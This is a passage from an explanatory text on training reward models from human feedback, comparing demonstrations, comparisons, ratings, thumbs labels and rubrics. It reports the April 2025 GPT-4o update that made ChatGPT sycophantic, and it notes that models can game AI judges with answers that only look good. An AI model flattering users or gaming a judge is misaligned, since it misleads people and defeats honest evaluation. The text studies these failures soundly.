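They also proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, unlimited comparisons always leave a smaller range than unlimited answers of any other single kind. The proof is short. A perfect demonstration shows that the best trajectory beats every alternative with the same starting point. A learner with unlimited comparisons can ask about each of those pairs, and also about pairs of poor trajectories, which demonstrations don't rank. The result is therefore nearly true by definition, and it holds only if the number of questions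 is ignored.

Demonstrations remained the most informative when the researchers tried budgets from 1 to 20 answers, with 100 random samples for each. A single demonstration left a narrow wedge, and further demonstrations changed it little. Comparisons narrowed the wedge steadily. After 15 to 20 answers it was nearly as narrow as the wedge from demonstrations, but on average it was never narrower. Corrections and stops levelled off early with much wider wedges. Corrections only compare trajectories that start in the same place, and a stop only gives information about what the robot would have met if it had continued on its trajectory.

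These budgets count the number of answers, not the time they take. In this grid world, one demonstration narrowed the range as much as very roughly 15 to 20 comparisons, so comparisons would be faster if a person could give more than about 20 in the time one demonstration takes. The contractors who trained the 2017 system would have given 20 comparisons in less than two minutes. Someone who has to learn to steer a robot arm with a joystick may well need longer than that to give one decent demonstration.

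Assuming that people never make mistakes also favours demonstrations. When the learner treats answers as strict inequalities, one mistake permanently rules out the true reward. If the owner absent-mindedly takes the short cut, the learner will conclude that the penalty for crossing the garden is at most twice that for using the path, and no later answer can restore the true ratio of three. Such mistakes are common when people steer robots, as the warehouse recordings showed.

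### What one environment cannot settle

Suppose the owner also hates Fido swimming in ponds, but there is no pond between the park and the house. No demonstration, comparison or correction on this walk can reveal what a pond costs. Larian and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a change $u$ to the weights satisfies

$$u \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) = 0$$

for every pair of trajectories $A$ and $B$ that are possible in an environment, then $w$ and $w + u$ produce the same answers to every question anyone could ask there. A second environment helps if it contains a pair for which this product isn't zero.

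A missing feature is the most obvious case, but features that always occur in the same proportion are another. If every route through the garden spent equal time in the pond and on the lawn, the learner could find out how bad the two are together but not how bad each one is. Fido would behave perfectly in that garden, and nobody would notice a problem until he visited a house with a pond and no lawn.

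To see how much the environment matters, Larian and colleagues generated 200 layouts of a six-cell grid and worked out which rewards fitted every optimal demonstration in each. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of possible rewards, but others left a large region even though the learner had every optimal demonstration.

They then designed an algorithm that spreads feedback over several environments:

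1. List every inequality that any answer in any of the environments could provide.
2. Choose the environment that provides the most inequalities, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the list is complete.
3. Within the chosen environments, choose individual answers in the same way.

The experiments used two families of 50 layouts, with ten of each kept for the final test. In a grid world of 36 cells, the learned policies were as good as the ideal ones on the layouts they had never seen, whichever kind of feedback the algorithm used. Demonstrations needed 4.3 layouts on average, emergency stops 5.8, comparisons 6.3 and corrections 6.9. The same number of answers from randomly chosen layouts led to clearly worse policies. The algorithm has to know the true reward to make its list, so a person who can't state what they want could not run it. Still, the results show that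 feedback from a few well-chosen environments can resolve uncertainty about the reward that would remain after any amount of feedback from only one of them.

In the second family of layouts, lava was much worse than anything else. With answers chosen at random, emergency stops led to better policies than comparisons did, although stops are the least informative kind of feedback in theory. People press the button just before the robot enters the lava, so a stop usually concerns the lava, which matters most. Two random trajectories seldom differ in how much lava they touch, so most of the comparisons were wasted. How much a kind of feedback reveals therefore depends a good deal on who or what chooses the questions.

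### Differences that no answer reveals

Some differences between reward functions cannot be detected in any environment, and the kind of feedback determines which ones. The first is a difference in scale. In the formula for reward-rational choice, the reward $R$ appears only multiplied by $\beta$, which measures how carefully the person chooses. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore give the same answers as a careless person with strong ones, so neither demonstrations nor comparisons can determine the size of the rewards unless the designer already knows $\beta$.

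Another is a constant bonus for every step, which stays hidden whenever the options last equally long, as it did with the two-second clips.

Demonstrations also hide the potentials that Ng, Harada and Russell recommended as safe hints. If we ignore discounting, rewarding rises in a potential and penalising falls changes the total for a trajectory by

$$\text{potential at the end} - \text{potential at the start}.$$

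The potential adds the same amount to every walk from the park gate to the front door, so watching the owner walk home reveals nothing about it. Comparing short clips can reveal it, because if one clip ends at the door and another in the street, the potential affects which has the higher total. This may be useful, since a person who prefers the first clip because it brings Fido closer to the door is in effect adding a potential to the reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

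Scores would reveal all of this if they equalled the total reward, but each rater has a private zero and unit, so the learner still can't determine the constant or the size of the rewards.

None of these hidden differences matters to a learner that only needs a good policy, except the constant when attempts vary in length.

### How far to trust each kind

A learner combines several kinds of feedback by multiplying the probabilities of all the answers and looking for the reward function that maximizes the product. When answers conflict, the value of $\beta$ for each kind of feedback determines which ones prevail.

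Suppose two goals are equally plausible: under the first, the path is worth 2 more than the short cut, and under the second it is worth 2 less. The owner steers a robot dog home with a joystick, and it takes the short cut through the garden. The owner then watches clips of both routes and prefers the path. If the learner assumes that $\beta$ is 1 for both kinds of feedback, the two pieces of feedback cancel and each goal still has a 50% chance. If it assumes that steering is so hard that $\beta$ is only 0.2 for demonstrations, and keeps 1 for comparisons, the first goal has an 83% chance. If it assumes 1 for demonstrations and 0.2 for comparisons, the first goal has a 17% chance. The same feedback can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how reliable the learner assumes the person is at each kind.

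A designer can estimate these values by giving people a known goal and checking how often their answers follow it. Many systems assume one value for everything. In a 2023 paper, Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues studied how such assumptions affect learning from several kinds of feedback.

Unreliability can also remove the advantage of a large option set. Suppose a driver chooses among five speeds, which are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from slowest to fastest if the driver likes speed, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 if the driver dislikes it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the driver picks their favourite speed only 24% of the time, and the choice conveys about 0.014 bits about which type of driver it is. If the same driver compares only the slowest and fastest speeds, they answer correctly 60% of the time, which conveys 0.028 bits. The comparison is twice as informative, even though the driver is no more reliable, because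 it leaves out the middle speeds, and choosing one of those gives little information about the driver's taste. With $\beta = 2$, either the choice or the comparison would almost completely determine which type of driver it is.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of how well different kinds of feedback work. They used ten simulated tasks, six with moving robots (including Hopper, Ant and a humanoid), one with a robot arm, and three with driving. For each task, a program generated 10,000 pieces of each of six kinds of feedback. Four of the kinds were scores from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. For the other two, the program grouped similar situations and actions into 10,000 clusters. A *description* gave the average reward of one cluster, and a *descriptive preference* said which of two clusters was better. They trained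 a reward model on each kind of feedback and then trained policies on each reward model.

Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Across the tasks, other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons, so comparisons are popular for reasons other than producing the best reward models. In three tasks, some kinds of feedback led to policies as good as expert policies trained on the true reward, but the policies for the swimmer and Ant fell well short of that level.

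Descriptions probably did well because they label single steps. A score or a comparison covers up to 50 steps, so the reward model has to infer which of them made the difference.

The reward models trained on demonstrations and corrections agreed poorly with the true reward, yet some of them produced good policies. Policies for the humanoid came close to expert performance with a demonstration-based reward model that correlated only weakly with the true reward. A close match with the true reward was therefore a poor guide to how well a policy would perform. Hidden potentials could explain part of this, because they change the reward values without changing which policy is best.

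Metz and colleagues also added errors of comparable size to each kind of feedback. Reward models trained on scores and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions. The policies often still performed well even when the reward models were much less accurate. For corrections, a moderate amount of error sometimes improved the policy. They suggest that the errors fell mostly on pairs that were almost equally good, which may have led the reward model to learn mainly from clear differences.

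With fewer answers, comparisons still performed relatively well, while scores and descriptions became noticeably less effective. The test was a little unfair to scores and descriptions because the program had derived the scoring bands and clusters from the full dataset.

Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. The researchers standardised the predictions of the six reward models and averaged them, which gives a bad source as much weight as a good one. On Half-Cheetah, a running robot, the combination matched the best single kind. On a two-legged walker, it was no better than the average result of the six kinds, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials on Half-Cheetah, every pair that left out corrections did better than either kind alone. Adding corrections, the weakest kind in those trials, made the results worse.

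These results don't measure human effort, because the feedback was simulated and a program can produce a demonstration as easily as a score. The demonstrations came from the best of several trained policies, which could control Hopper's joints more skillfully than any person could. The scores came from dividing the range of true totals into ten equal bands, so the simulated rater had no personal scale. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, a person would need 8 to 14 hours to make 10,000 comparisons. To give 10,000 descriptions, the person would have to say how good it is, on average, for a robot to have certain joint angles and speeds while pushing its motors in a certain way. That is little easier than writing a reward function by hand.

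The simulation also can't show how reliable each kind of feedback is when it comes from people, because Metz and colleagues chose similar amounts of error for every kind. Real people may make far more errors in demonstrations than in comparisons.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

If a demonstration rules out most reward functions at once and comparisons can distinguish among the rest, it makes sense to start with demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues used this order for Atari games in 2018, and Bıyık and colleagues used it in robotics in 2022. Chatbot developers do much the same, and Brown and colleagues describe this order as the standard approach.

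Palan and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with a method called DemPref. It starts with all weights equally likely, then raises the probability of those that fit the demonstrations. Next, it chooses pairs of trajectories to compare so that either answer will rule out as much of the remaining probability as possible. Because the two stages have separate values of $\beta$, a designer can trust the comparisons more than the demonstrations.

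In simulation, one demonstration replaced many comparisons. Without a demonstration, the method needed 30 comparisons in a driving simulator, 35 in a spacecraft-landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm to estimate the weights as accurately as it did with one demonstration and ten comparisons.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one in the landing game and, early on, in the driving simulator. With the robot arm, three were worse than one but better than none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and Palan and colleagues think several poor ones made the learner confident in the wrong weights, which it then had to correct using the comparisons.

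They also found that the learner can limit the damage by offering the demonstration as a third option beside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and the top choice replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving simulator, ten of these questions worked as well as about 20 ordinary ones after a good demonstration, and as well as far more than 25 after a poor one.

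Fifteen people then tried DemPref on a real robot arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target, avoid a block and stay low over the table. Each person trained the arm with five demonstrations and inverse reinforcement learning, and also with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They gave the demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. The researchers had chosen these numbers because the two methods worked about equally well when a simulated person taught the robot.

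The two methods had performed equally in simulation, but real participants judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that method for future use. Both differences were statistically significant. Many participants had struggled to steer the arm, and one wrote that the demonstrations were hard for someone who was not "kinetically gifted". Most likely, people's demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones, while their comparisons were about as good.

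The demonstrations also came from a single layout, while the tests used different ones. In several cases, the learner had weighted avoiding the block so heavily that the arm did not reach for the target when the block stood closer to the robot. Steering carefully around a block is consistent with either a mild or a strong penalty for collisions, just as walking along the path is consistent with many penalties for crossing the garden.

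Participants did not find the combined method easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several people complained about the wait. One had trouble telling what difference the two trajectories were meant to show. The study had no group that gave only comparisons, so it shows the value of adding comparisons to a demonstration but not the value of the demonstration itself.

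A simulated experiment fills part of that gap. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, turned a few imperfect demonstrations into comparisons without asking anyone. Their method works like this:

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Run copies of it in a learned simulation of the environment, replacing some of its actions with random ones.
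3. Assume that the demonstrations beat all of these runs, and that a run with fewer random actions beats one with more.
4. Train the reward model on these rankings before asking a person for any real comparisons.

In a simple maze, every version of the learner received 60 comparisons. Without demonstrations, it solved the maze in none of 16 tests after 18 practice attempts, 9 after 24 and all 16 after 30. With two demonstrations beforehand, it succeeded in all 16 tests after 18 attempts. The task was much harder when the learner had only pictures of the maze. It succeeded in 4 of 16 tests with 1,000 comparisons alone and in 11 of 16 when it also had ten demonstrations.

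The answers came from a program that never made a mistake and skipped pairs that were nearly equal. All versions in each maze received the same number of comparisons, so the results show that demonstrations reduced the practice needed or improved the policy, but not how many comparisons they would have saved.

The learned simulation can also generate the clips that people compare, so a person can reject dangerous behaviour before a real robot tries it. Liu and colleagues trained Hopper to do a backflip in this way, although the comparisons came from the hand-written backflip formula rather than from people.

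### Using both at once

A reward model trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons may lose what it learned from the demonstrations, because nothing in the second stage preserves it. Brown and colleagues therefore designed LEOPARD, which trains on both kinds of feedback throughout.

They first had to deal with a practical problem in reward-rational choice. A demonstration is a choice from every trajectory the robot could perform, and nobody can add up the rewards of an endless list. LEOPARD compares the demonstration only with trajectories the learner has actually produced. If $\tau$ is a demonstration and $W$ is the set of trajectories that count as worse, the probability is

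$$P = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' \in W} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}.$$

The set $W$ contains everything the policy has done so far and any demonstrations that rank below $\tau$. As the policy improves, $W$ comes to include better attempts, so the reward model has to make finer distinctions. However, if the policy ever outperforms the demonstrator, the method will still treat the demonstration as better, and only the comparisons can correct this.

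Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each. The table shows the average final reward under the true reward function. The older methods had four possible settings, and the table gives their best result for each task.

| Feedback and method | Half-Cheetah | Walking past a cliff | Landing a spacecraft | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds at once (LEOPARD) | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
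| Demonstrations, then comparisons (older methods) | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Demonstrations only (LEOPARD) | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons only (LEOPARD) | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations only (older method) | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD did far better with both kinds of feedback than the two-stage approach. The order of the stages may not be the reason, because the methods also differed in other ways. LEOPARD also learned from a ranking of the demonstrations, which the older methods could not use. On Half-Cheetah, it did much better than the older method even when both had only demonstrations.

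The last row shows that the older method did better in all four tasks with demonstrations alone than with demonstrations followed by comparisons. It had twice as many demonstrations when it used only those, which may explain some of the difference. But halving the demonstrations and adding a large set of comparisons should not reduce the cliff score from 849 to 1, so the comparison stage probably overwrote some of what the method had learned from demonstrations. (The cliff figures leave out runs with extreme losses, including seven of the 16 runs for the score of 1.) The TREND method for robot arms avoided this problem by continuing to copy its demonstrations while it learned from comparisons.

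The table gives less support to the idea that mixing is better than choosing one kind. The mixture contained half the usual number of demonstrations and half the usual number of comparisons. It had the highest average of the three LEOPARD versions on two tasks, but variation between runs could explain its lead over demonstrations alone. Demonstrations alone had the highest average on the other two tasks, and comparisons alone had the lowest on all four.

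LEOPARD can also learn from examples of what not to do. On the cliff task, where the main thing to avoid is walking off the edge, adding these examples to the ordinary demonstrations gave the best result of all, 883. On Half-Cheetah and Ant, adding them made the results much worse.

These tests favored demonstrations. Brown and colleagues took them from the best of several programs trained on the true reward, while the simulated comparisons contained random errors. By contrast, Palan and colleagues' participants used a keyboard to control a robot arm with seven joints, and four extra demonstrations from them helped less than 15 comparisons.

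## What are people asked for when language models are trained?

Most people can do chatbot tasks such as answering a question, tidying up a letter or telling a short story, so chatbot developers, unlike Hopper's, can ask for demonstrations. Developers began with demonstrations, then moved most of the human effort to comparisons, and more recently have used other language models for part of the judging.

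### One prompt through InstructGPT

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned only to continue text from the internet, and it often failed to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned it into InstructGPT in three stages. One of their sample prompts requests a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. If this prompt went through all three stages, the following would happen:

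1. A contractor writes the story, and GPT-3 learns to imitate it. The researchers collected written answers to about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces between four and nine stories, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. A reward model learns from the rankings, using the Bradley–Terry loss. This stage covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model writes new stories, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model of stage 1. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no further human answers.

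Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. A ranking of four stories contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the second stage produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they kept the comparisons from each ranking together in training. Because comparisons do not determine a zero point for the reward scale, the researchers set it so that the contractors' own written answers scored zero on average.

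About 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI chose them using a test that measured, among other things, how well their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they answered sensitive prompts. They agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings it was trained on and 70% of those made by other contractors.

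Contractors then compared the largest InstructGPT model with three versions of GPT-3 of the same size:

| InstructGPT's opponent | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the plain prompt | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt containing examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on the written answers only | 73% |

The last row shows how much the rankings and reinforcement learning added to training on the written answers. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of what the written answers contributed on their own. Winning 85% of the time against plain GPT-3 implies a score gap of 1.73, and winning 73% of the time against the model trained only on written answers implies a gap of about 1.0. The remaining 0.7 or so is the contribution of the written answers, enough to beat plain GPT-3 about two times in three. Even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion adjustable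 numbers beat plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

These results do not isolate the effect of ranking answers instead of writing them, because the second stage also used more than twice as many prompts, and from a different mix of sources. Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts that had written answers, whereas 80% of the ranked prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did the prompts in the final test. Some of the gain in the last row may therefore come from practice on more realistic requests. The gain does not seem to come from matching the tastes of particular judges, because contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

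### Why developers moved from writing to comparing

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it trained a family of chatbots, describes a much larger shift from written examples to comparisons. Meta's researchers set aside millions of ready-made examples because many were poor, commissioned their own, and stopped after 27,540. When they compared 180 of these written answers with answers from the model trained on them, the model's were often just as good. They then focused on collecting comparisons, gathering 1.4 million in 14 weekly batches, the last about 45 times as large as the first.

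Many of the team originally preferred written answers, because each one contains much more information than a choice between two answers. They later saw two drawbacks. Even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and a model trained to imitate them learns the careless answers along with the good ones. Such a model also cannot do better than the best annotators, whereas a person choosing between two answers can recognise one that is better than anything they could have written.

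The first drawback is poor demonstrations again, which a reward model can get around by learning to give careless answers low scores. But the claim that people are more consistent when they compare answers was a judgement, which *Llama 2* hedges with "arguably". The worst answers disappeared as training went on, but the team did not test whether spending a similar amount of money on better-written demonstrations would also have removed them.

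Comparing also became harder as the chatbot improved. Annotators chose the better answer and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The share of pairs rated negligibly better rose sharply over the 14 batches. The reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs rated significantly better, but on only 55% of those rated negligibly better, where guessing at random would give 50%.

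### Using the size of a preference

These grades keep some of the information about strength that a bare choice discards. Meta put them into the Bradley–Terry loss as a *margin* $m$:

$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}} - m)}}.$$

In one version, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. The researchers had to choose these numbers because the grades give only an order. Suppose the reward model scores the better answer 2 points higher. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13, and training hardly changes the rewards. With a margin of 3, the loss is 1.31, and training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. The loss falls to 0.13 only when the gap reaches 5.

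The benefit was small. A margin of this size raised the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness from 62.5% to 62.9%, and margins a third as large raised it to 63.0%. The larger margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs where one answer was clearly better, but slightly lowered it on pairs where the difference was negligible. They also pushed the rewards towards two extremes, which can disrupt a reinforcement learning algorithm. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank with scale, and most developers now keep only the record of which answer was preferred.

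In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) multiplied the ordinary loss by the grade, so that a pair marked "much better" counts three times as much as one marked "slightly better". This is equivalent to showing the reward model the same pair three times. Unlike requiring a bigger gap, it makes no assumption about how far apart the two rewards should end up.

### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

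Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA mainly wanted to know whether ratings or preferences train a better reward model. Earlier comparisons were inconclusive because the two kinds of data came from different prompts. Their annotators rated two answers to each prompt from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which answer was better and by how much, and wrote a reason. Three to five people judged most pairs, and 7,118 pairs remained after filtering.

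The researchers trained reward models on the ratings to predict the numbers by minimising the squared error, and trained Bradley–Terry models on the preferences. They tested both kinds of model on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

| What the reward model learned from | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
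| Preferences, without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The best rating-based and comparison-based models scored almost the same, so this evidence suggests that the choice between rating and comparing matters less than using everything the annotators supply. Combining the two did best, and extending the change made by the preference stage by about half raised the score further, to 94.1. All these differences are small, though, and the benchmark tests only whether a reward model picks the better answer.

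Annotators' preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences. Annotators always rated the answers just before comparing them, so the ratings and preferences may have agreed more than they would if different people had supplied each.

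Ratings have a practical advantage after training because a model trained on helpfulness ratings produces scores that have meaning on their own. A 4 is a perfectly helpful answer and a 0 is an unhelpful one, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best preference model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and a reward of −14 can only be judged by comparing it with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt.

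Agreement figures for datasets like this can depend on which judgements are kept. The raw preferences had a weighted Cohen's kappa of only 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.84. Dropping pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.88. This filtering probably makes the training data cleaner, but keeping the judgements that agree is bound to raise agreement, so the final figure is weak evidence of how reliably people make comparisons.

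Graded comparisons can also reintroduce the problem of lenient and stern raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 graded comparisons through two companies. One company's annotators most often called one answer "better", while the other company's annotators gave preferences that clustered around no difference. The second group may have been more cautious, or their prompts may have been easier, making the answers closer in quality. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

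### Thumbs up or thumbs down

Chatbot users rarely see two answers side by side, and few would fill in a form with five scales, but they may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for training a language model on single answers marked good or bad. The method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, takes its name and central idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

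Like DPO, KTO needs no separate reward model and starts from how much more probable training has made an answer, $r = \ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$. DPO compares $r$ for the preferred answer with $r$ for the rejected one. KTO has no second answer, so it uses a reference point $z$, which is the average of $r$ over the answers the model would give. In its basic form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{good}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(r-z)}}, \qquad L_{\text{bad}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(z-r)}},$$

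where $k$ sets how quickly the loss levels off. Suppose $k$ is 1, $z$ is 0.2 and training has made an answer three times as probable, so that $r$ is 1.1. The loss is 0.29 if the user liked the answer and 0.71 if they disliked it. Training can't reduce the loss simply by moving the model far from where it started, because that raises $z$ as well. The model has to learn what sets the good answers apart.

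KTO also handles unexpected labels differently. Under Bradley–Terry, a comparison that strongly contradicts the reward model changes it the most. Under KTO, a label has the most effect when $r$ is close to $z$, and less as $r$ moves away in either direction. With $k = 1$, a "good" label on an answer 5 points below the reference point has less than 3% of the maximum effect. This protects the model from mistaken clicks, but a correct label that contradicts the model as strongly has just as little effect.

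In tests on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. Switching from DPO to KTO, with nothing else changed, raised the score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%. KTO still outperformed DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples, provided that they gave the remaining ones more weight. This matters because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may well come in very unequal numbers.

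Hardly any of the labels in these experiments were real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users. The researchers took existing comparisons and labelled every winner good and every loser bad. They admit this is naive, since the loser may be an excellent answer that was only slightly worse than the winner. In one test they kept only one answer to each prompt, so that no pairs remained. The model trained with KTO on this data beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error are almost 4 points each, so the two may be equally good. The experiments show that a language model can learn from good-or-bad labels, but they don't show that the labels users actually give are worth learning from.

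### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began to withdraw the update, which took about 24 hours.

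ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found that signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks get a fifth of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If they get half, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.60, even though the individual scores are the same.

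OpenAI's automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and how much people used the model. If users click on what pleases them in the moment, a model trained to earn clicks will do well in a test that counts clicks. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

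The thumbs ratings may not be the only cause, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says each change "may have played a part", and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The trial also included comparisons, so the episode is not evidence that comparisons are safer than ratings. Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, the users were rating answers about themselves with no guidelines to follow, and it is easy to prefer an answer that takes one's own side.

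### From a thumb to a list of reasons

A thumbs-down also doesn't show whether the user disliked the facts, the length or the tone, so a learner has to guess. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recovered the reasons from a public dataset of written comments, in which more than 7,000 annotators had each written a paragraph about individual answers. A language model turned every comment into *principles*, each marked yes or no. For example, a remark that some code would be better with explanatory notes became "includes inline comments: no".

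The model had to quote the words that supported each principle, and the researchers discarded principles whose quotation did not match the comment. They also dropped the 14% of principles that the answer only partly met, because words such as "slightly" mean different things to different people. They then kept a principle only if the annotators of that answer had independently made a similar point. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles remained. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle 89% of the time.

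A reward model trained on this data receives a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts whether the answer meets the principle. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no judgments because people use five-point scales differently. They report that such models beat Bradley–Terry models trained on matching data. Unlike with an ordinary reward model, a developer can also change the principle after training, for instance to reward clarity in one product and brevity in another.

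### How a rubric becomes a reward

A *rubric* goes one step further by listing the criteria for a particular prompt before anyone has answered it, like a teacher's marking scheme. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, describe a system that does this without any human comparisons:

1. A language model (GPT-5 in their experiments) reads the prompt and writes a list of criteria, each with a weight.
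2. A second model finds requirements that a program can check, such as a maximum length, and writes the code to check them.
3. During training, a third model marks each new answer against each criterion as "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. It also gives the whole answer a mark out of 10.
4. The system combines the results into one number, which serves as the reward.

Suppose the prompt about the bear and the seal also requires a title and no more than 300 words. An invented rubric and the judge's verdicts on one story might be:

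| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bear and the seal become friends through something they do | 3 | yes | 3 |
| The return home is part of the plot | 2 | part | 1 |
| The story contains a memorable image | 1 | no | 0 |

The rubric score is the weighted average, (3 + 1 + 0)/6, or 0.67. The story is short enough but has no title, so it passes one of the two programmed checks and scores 0.5. The judge gives it 8 out of 10 overall, or 0.8. If $s_r$, $s_c$ and $s_g$ are these three scores and $a$ is the weight of the overall mark, the reward is

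$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + a\,s_g}{2 + a}.$$

With $a = 1$, the reward is 0.66. The learning algorithm collects several stories for the same prompt and makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward includes an overall mark because a story can meet every criterion and still be dull. Weng and colleagues gradually reduced the overall mark's weight during training.

Unlike a plain comparison, this reward can reflect how much each criterion matters. But it requires choosing weights, as the hand-written backflip formula did, and here a language model chooses them separately for each of 13,000 prompts.

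The rubrics improved the judge model's accuracy. On the second version of RewardBench, the judge chose the right answer 80.0% of the time by itself and 85.1% with the full system, slightly ahead of a leading trained reward model at 84.1%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the full system reached 91.1%, compared with 92.8% for the same reward model and 86.2% for NVIDIA's model trained on principles from human comments. The rubrics account for only part of the lead over NVIDIA's model, because the judge already scored 87.5% without them.

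When the researchers trained four language models with this reward, average scores on five benchmarks rose by between 4.7 and 8.7 points. Some of the gains are in following instructions that a program can check. Gains in open-ended writing are harder to interpret, because language models usually grade those benchmarks too. A model trained to score well with one AI judge may score well with another even if readers don't like its answers, and a judge can give a high score to an answer that only looks good.

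### How far have AI judges replaced people?

For problems with a definite answer, such as mathematics and competitive programming, developers no longer need a person to judge each answer, because a program can compare the result with the known solution or run the code. Wang and colleagues noted in *RLBFF* that by September 2025, recent downloadable general-purpose models were learning from both human feedback and such checks. A simple check, however, may reject a correct answer of "180 minutes" because the stored answer is "3 hours".

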